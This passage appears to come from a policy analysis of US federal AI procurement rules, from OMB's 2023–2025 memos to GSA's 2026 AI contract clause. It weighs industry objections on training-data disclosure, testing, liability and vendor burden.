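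Some evidence supports Nodurft's prediction that agencies would take different approaches. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, while the State Department allowed generative AI but required a person to review everything it produced. A vendor could hardly have sold the same chatbot to both on the same terms. But these rules governed employees' use of AI and do not show that each agency demanded different documents from vendors.

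The evidence for his claim about cautious officials is weaker. Brookings describes a risk-averse culture that makes it harder to adopt AI, but it treats this as a long-standing feature of government and does not blame the memo. Its interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies suggest that White House directives could help, because under both Biden and Trump they often gave staff a justification for trying new things. This evidence comes partly from people whose pilots had succeeded, and people whose projects failed in review might disagree.

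None of these studies measured whether small vendors left the federal market, stayed out of it or found the costs manageable. Large suppliers feature heavily in the 2025 inventory, in which Government Executive counted 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. But Microsoft would probably have sold plenty of software under any rules, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the rules deterred potential competitors. OMB asks agencies to name any vendor involved in each individually reported use. A researcher could match those names to company size and follow them from year to year, although the inventories would still miss companies that never tried to sell to the government.

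Vendors as a group do not seem to have left the federal AI market. According to Brookings, contractors built or helped build about 63% of the 2025 AI uses for which agencies reported who developed them, and 72% of those in full operation. These figures are rough because agencies did not report this for most uses.

The Alliance did not discuss fixed costs for small agencies, which may also matter. The average large agency went from 114 reported AI uses in 2024 to 211 in 2025, while the average small one went from four to five. Brookings suggests that differences in mission explain part of this gap and that differences in resources may explain some of the rest. An agency with a few hundred employees still needs a Chief AI Officer but has fewer projects to spread the work across.

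### The 2025 rules

Under M-25-21, agencies still have to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, get an independent review and monitor how it performs. OMB's reporting form also has fields for operator training, a fail-safe, appeals, and consultation with users and the public. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place and told them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

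Several changes should help vendors. An agency can now run a small, temporary pilot without meeting all the practices if its Chief AI Officer certifies the project. It must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part. This goes further than the draft's exclusion for evaluating a purchase, because staff can use the product in real work. OMB also told agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance and asked the officers' council to develop shared templates. Both instructions are close to what Nodurft wanted, but neither requires an agency to accept a vendor's existing test results.

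Waivers work much as before. The Chief AI Officer must personally approve each one, renew it annually and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to post the first summaries under the new memo.

For other decisions, OMB's M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of AI. This may speed up approvals, since a project no longer has to wait for one officer. But more people will be interpreting the same rules, which could lead to the inconsistency Nodurft feared.

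Two agencies within Homeland Security already seem to have reached opposite answers to similar doubts about whether an AI use is high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement ruled that uses on OMB's list were not high-impact when the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection called its own uses high-impact even though it noted that the output was not the sole basis, Brookings found. "Principal basis" and "sole basis" are not quite the same test.

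So far, much of this inconsistency has spared vendors work. Agencies across the government decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB had presumed they were, FedScoop reported. Some agencies also removed the label from other uses around the April 2026 deadline. Even where agencies kept it, Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. The agencies may have done the work without reporting it. If they haven't, the main risk is to the people whose benefits, medical care or immigration cases the AI affects.

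## What vendors must disclose and accept in contracts

Two parts of the draft memo affected vendors. The impact assessment, one of the minimum practices, required agencies to examine the data behind any rights- or safety-impacting AI, and for a commercial product most of that data belongs to the vendor. A separate section gave agencies non-binding advice on AI contracts. In 2023 Nodurft objected to the data requirement and said little about the contract advice. By 2026 much of that advice had become binding contract language, and the Alliance was objecting to that too.

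### The data duty and the contract advice

In the draft, Young told agencies to assess the quality of the data that went into designing, training, testing and running an AI system, and whether it suited the task. They had to document at least:

- where the data came from and how good it was
- how it related to the task
- whether it covered the range of cases the AI would meet in use
- whether the source was reliable
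- how anyone had measured and limited errors, including errors from training on other AI systems' output

An agency that could not get the data "after a reasonable effort" had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the provider instead.

Nodurft wanted OMB to say clearly that companies did not have to disclose proprietary data for review, and that a summary of the training data's characteristics would be enough. He suggested that if agencies wanted to understand how a model was developed, they look at testing, known limitations, guidelines for intended use and example performance results.

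The two sides were closer than Nodurft's testimony implies, because the draft already allowed a description in place of the data. But it allowed this only after the agency had tried to get the data itself, while he wanted a summary to be enough from the start. They may also have had different lengths in mind, since the draft's description had to cover every item on the list above and a "summary description of the characteristics" could be a single paragraph.

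The draft's contract advice was looser. It suggested documenting products with model and data cards, which briefly describe how a developer built a model or dataset and where it falls short. It also said data rights should cover improvements such as cleaning and labeling. It said agencies should check performance claims in the setting where they planned to use the product, and consider terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on federal information without express permission. For generative AI, it encouraged agencies to require the ability to label AI-generated content and outside red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

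Nodurft's testimony doesn't mention the training ban, the government's data rights, red-teaming or labels. One of his headings is "Clarify Data ownership", but the paragraph under it is about disclosure. He may have seen no urgency in fighting recommendations. SIIA asked OMB not to commit to a single labeling standard while the technology was still new. But neither SIIA nor the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the training ban. Large vendors commonly promise business customers the same thing, so the ban would probably have been little burden to them.

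### Testing the output or examining the data

SIIA argued more fully against examining training data, saying that this would often reveal little about how a system performs and that the money would be better spent on real-world tests. It also called the compilation of training data a commercial secret "with significant competitive value", and feared that vendors could lose trade secret protection if an agency disclosed it. OMB summarized similar comments in its response. Some commenters said it was infeasible to document datasets of hundreds of gigabytes, and some wanted the duty to cover only the data an agency adds when it fine-tunes a vendor's model.

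Much of this is right. A tester can measure how often a program misreads a benefits form without knowing how the vendor trained it, and no reviewer could read hundreds of gigabytes of training text. But the draft already required real-world testing, and the dispute was over whether agencies also needed to know about the training data.

OMB thought they did, because research had shown that flawed training data "significantly influences" how an AI system performs later. Its response did not name a study. EPIC, a privacy group, warned that government AI systems can hide bias in data in ways that undermine people's civil rights and access to services.

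A test can miss such a flaw. Suppose a model learns from ten years of disability rulings by an office that wrongly rejected many claims for chronic pain. If the agency tests the model against other rulings from that office, the model will score well because those rulings contain the same mistake. A reviewer who knew where the training data came from would have reason to test chronic pain claims separately, using new decisions by other examiners.

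Test results can also mislead if the model saw the test questions during training, which M-24-10 advised agencies to guard against. The "example performance results" Nodurft offered are even weaker evidence if the vendor picks the examples.

But the reviewer in the disability example needs only a sentence naming the office and the years, not the raw files. SIIA's example of an acceptable summary, a statement that a model was trained on medical literature, would be too vague for many uses because it doesn't specify which patients the literature covered. The Alliance was right that agencies rarely need a vendor's whole dataset, but they do need a description detailed enough for them to decide what to test. Test results are a poor substitute for that description.

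OMB's final position was close to this one. It acknowledged the need to protect intellectual property and said that the phrase "sufficient descriptive information" already covered the request for summaries. It kept the duty to assess vendors' data, including its provenance and preparation, and rejected other commenters' requests that agencies publish source code and training data. The final memo, like the draft, allowed most of what Nodurft asked for, but it did not include the flat assurance he wanted on proprietary data.

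The Chamber had asked more broadly that agencies be able to waive minimum practices in order to protect organizations' sensitive information. That seems a poor reason to skip a safety test, since an agency can usually protect such information with a confidentiality agreement.

### From advice to requirements

M-24-10 did not prescribe contract language, though many commenters had wanted example clauses, particularly to protect companies' trade secrets. OMB replied that, consistent with the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, the memo would only recommend responsible practices, and it left the rest to the procurement action it had promised. OMB also added recommendations on buying biometric identification systems and on the environmental impact of AI services that need a lot of computing power.

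OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) appeared on 29 March, the day after M-24-10, and gave the public until 29 April to comment on AI purchasing. SIIA (2024) repeated its request for guidance on standard terms and intellectual property protections, and wanted OMB to bar agencies from publishing vendors' protected information. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, by contrast named a lack of vendor transparency as one of two key gaps in federal AI buying. OMB also met industry leaders in July, according to the White House (2024).

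In September 2024, M-24-18 turned much of the earlier advice into instructions. It required agencies to make sure that vendors supplied the information the agencies needed to carry out the minimum practices, a requirement the draft had only implied. But the memo applied to solicitations issued from late March 2025, and OMB replaced it on 3 April, so it had little time to affect contracts.

Its replacement, M-25-22, was shorter and friendlier to vendors in tone, but it required agencies' contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial or public AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent. In 2023, agencies only had to consider this. M-25-22 also put more weight on avoiding dependence on a single vendor and on buying American AI. It required the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the contracts many other agencies use to buy commercial products, to set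 up an online repository of procurement tools. The repository was for officials writing contracts, so it was not quite the shared store of product and testing documents that Nodurft had asked for.

### GSA's first clause

GSA went further in 2026 and wrote a standard AI clause for its contracts. It issued the first draft on 6 March and initially gave companies two weeks to comment, according to *AI for Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. MeriTalk reported that the draft came shortly after President Trump barred agencies from using the AI company Anthropic's tools. Anthropic had refused to loosen safeguards against using its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

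GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The AI could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own policies, although the vendor would not have to retrain the model. The clause also contained these terms:

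- The government would own its inputs, the AI's outputs and any custom development, and the vendor could not use government data to train or improve AI models.
- The vendor could use only American AI systems, with no components that foreign entities had made or controlled.
- The AI had to summarize its intermediate steps, including how it chose between models and where it retrieved information.
- The government could test the AI at any time with its own benchmarks, and did not have to reveal how they worked.
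- The vendor had to make "commercial efforts" to keep the AI truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". If it failed to comply and the government ended the contract for that reason, the vendor would pay reasonable decommissioning costs.
- The clause would override the vendor's own commercial terms.

The draft was fairly accommodating on the question Nodurft had raised in 2023. It called for existing commercial documentation, under confidentiality protections, including known limitations, performance metrics and testing methods. It did not expressly call for training data, but it did require any other information an agency needed for its impact assessment, which could have included a description of the data.

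The Alliance objected to almost everything else. In comments it shared with MeriTalk, it wrote that vendors would have to "build and maintain a parallel, Government-only product distinct from their commercial product". TechNet (2026) used nearly the same sentence, so the two groups probably shared a draft, and their argument is better treated as one industry view than as two independent findings. The Alliance also complained of undefined terms and asked GSA to clarify its evaluation criteria, follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, and limit vendors' liability. It said that because generative AI works by probability, vendors should have to make "reasonable efforts" at truthfulness rather than meet a strict standard. It warned again that smaller companies would suffer most.

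The argument that vendors would need a parallel product for the government is convincing for some terms. A company that serves all its customers from one system would have needed different refusal rules, different logs and perhaps different components for the government. A literal reading of the ban on foreign components could have excluded widely used open-source software because its authors lived in Canada. Other terms were more ordinary, since cloud companies routinely keep customers' data logically separate. Amazon, an Alliance member, already runs separate cloud regions for government work, so a government version is plainly possible for the largest vendors. It would have been harder for a start-up with one product and a few engineers.

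### What changed after comments

GSA extended the first comment period to 3 April and published a revised clause on 17 June. It planned a listening session for 14 July, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and took comments until 3 August.

The revision made substantial concessions to companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA dropped the sweeping license and added protection for trade secrets and for data a vendor already owned. A vendor would also get written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract for cause. GSA limited the clause to large language models that process government data, although another law firm, PilieroMazza, found the obligations on companies it still covers "far more detailed and enforceable". The revision kept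 the ban on training with government data, according to PubKGroup.

Many companies were still unhappy. PSC (2026), a contractors' group, welcomed the narrower license and a more risk-based approach to foreign ownership, but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download and run these models, so the developer may have no relationship with the government. Palantir, another Alliance member, sells a platform that runs other companies' models, and did not think it should be responsible for models it could not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

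GSA released the next version around 1 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its acquisition regulation before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the main changes, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives more detail on the clause's scope.

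| | March draft | June revision | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI capabilities in GSA contracts | Language models that process government data | As in June, but only when the government is buying the AI |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; principles mostly gone |
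| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every provider | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

Most of the changes favored vendors, but GSA also expressly included AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so the clause now clearly covers some everyday office software. The government kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must still provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request.

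The argument over government data had meanwhile moved from whether vendors could train on it to what counted as government data. A vendor may want usage records to find faults, but the records could reveal what an agency is working on. GSA responded by defining "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The definition closely follows a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed at the listening session.

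The evidence that comments mattered is stronger here than in 2024. A GSA spokesperson said the revised clause reflected the agency's engagement with stakeholders, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the clause included changes some industry groups had requested. The Alliance had asked for "reasonable efforts" and a limit on liability, and the final text has both. Other groups had also pressed GSA, so the Alliance can claim at most part of the credit.

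### The Alliance under two administrations

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Nodurft as saying that the October text contained "many improvements" but that "several areas", which he did not name, could still keep technology companies out of the public sector. CDT, which had wanted stricter rules than the Alliance in 2023, also called the new version a significant improvement, so GSA had not simply given way to industry.

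Under both Biden and Trump, the Alliance asked the government to define its terms, protect companies' proprietary information and buy products roughly as vendors already sell them. It was at least as critical of the Trump administration's clause as of the Biden administration's memo, and arguably more so, which makes sense because the clause would have bound its members directly.

The Alliance's positions on testing are less obviously consistent. In 2023 Nodurft wanted agencies to judge models mainly by testing, but when GSA proposed to do so in 2026, the Alliance called the criteria unclear. The two positions are compatible, because a vendor can hardly correct a failure without knowing what the test measured. But GSA had a good reason to keep some benchmarks secret, since a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Publishing the criteria while withholding the questions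 would have met both concerns.

The Alliance also wanted uniform rules in 2023, and a standard GSA clause would have supplied some uniformity, but the Alliance cared at least as much about their content. Nodurft returned to both themes on 13 October 2026 in FedScoop, where he praised a wider rewrite of federal purchasing rules. He liked a proposal that commercial software should come with the rights in the license the government bought, and wanted limits on agencies' freedom to tailor clauses, so that a company selling one product to two agencies "isn't held to two sets of rules". Under the proposed rules, an agency would need to issue a deviation to add a clause. His article did not mention that GSA had just used a deviation to issue its AI clause.
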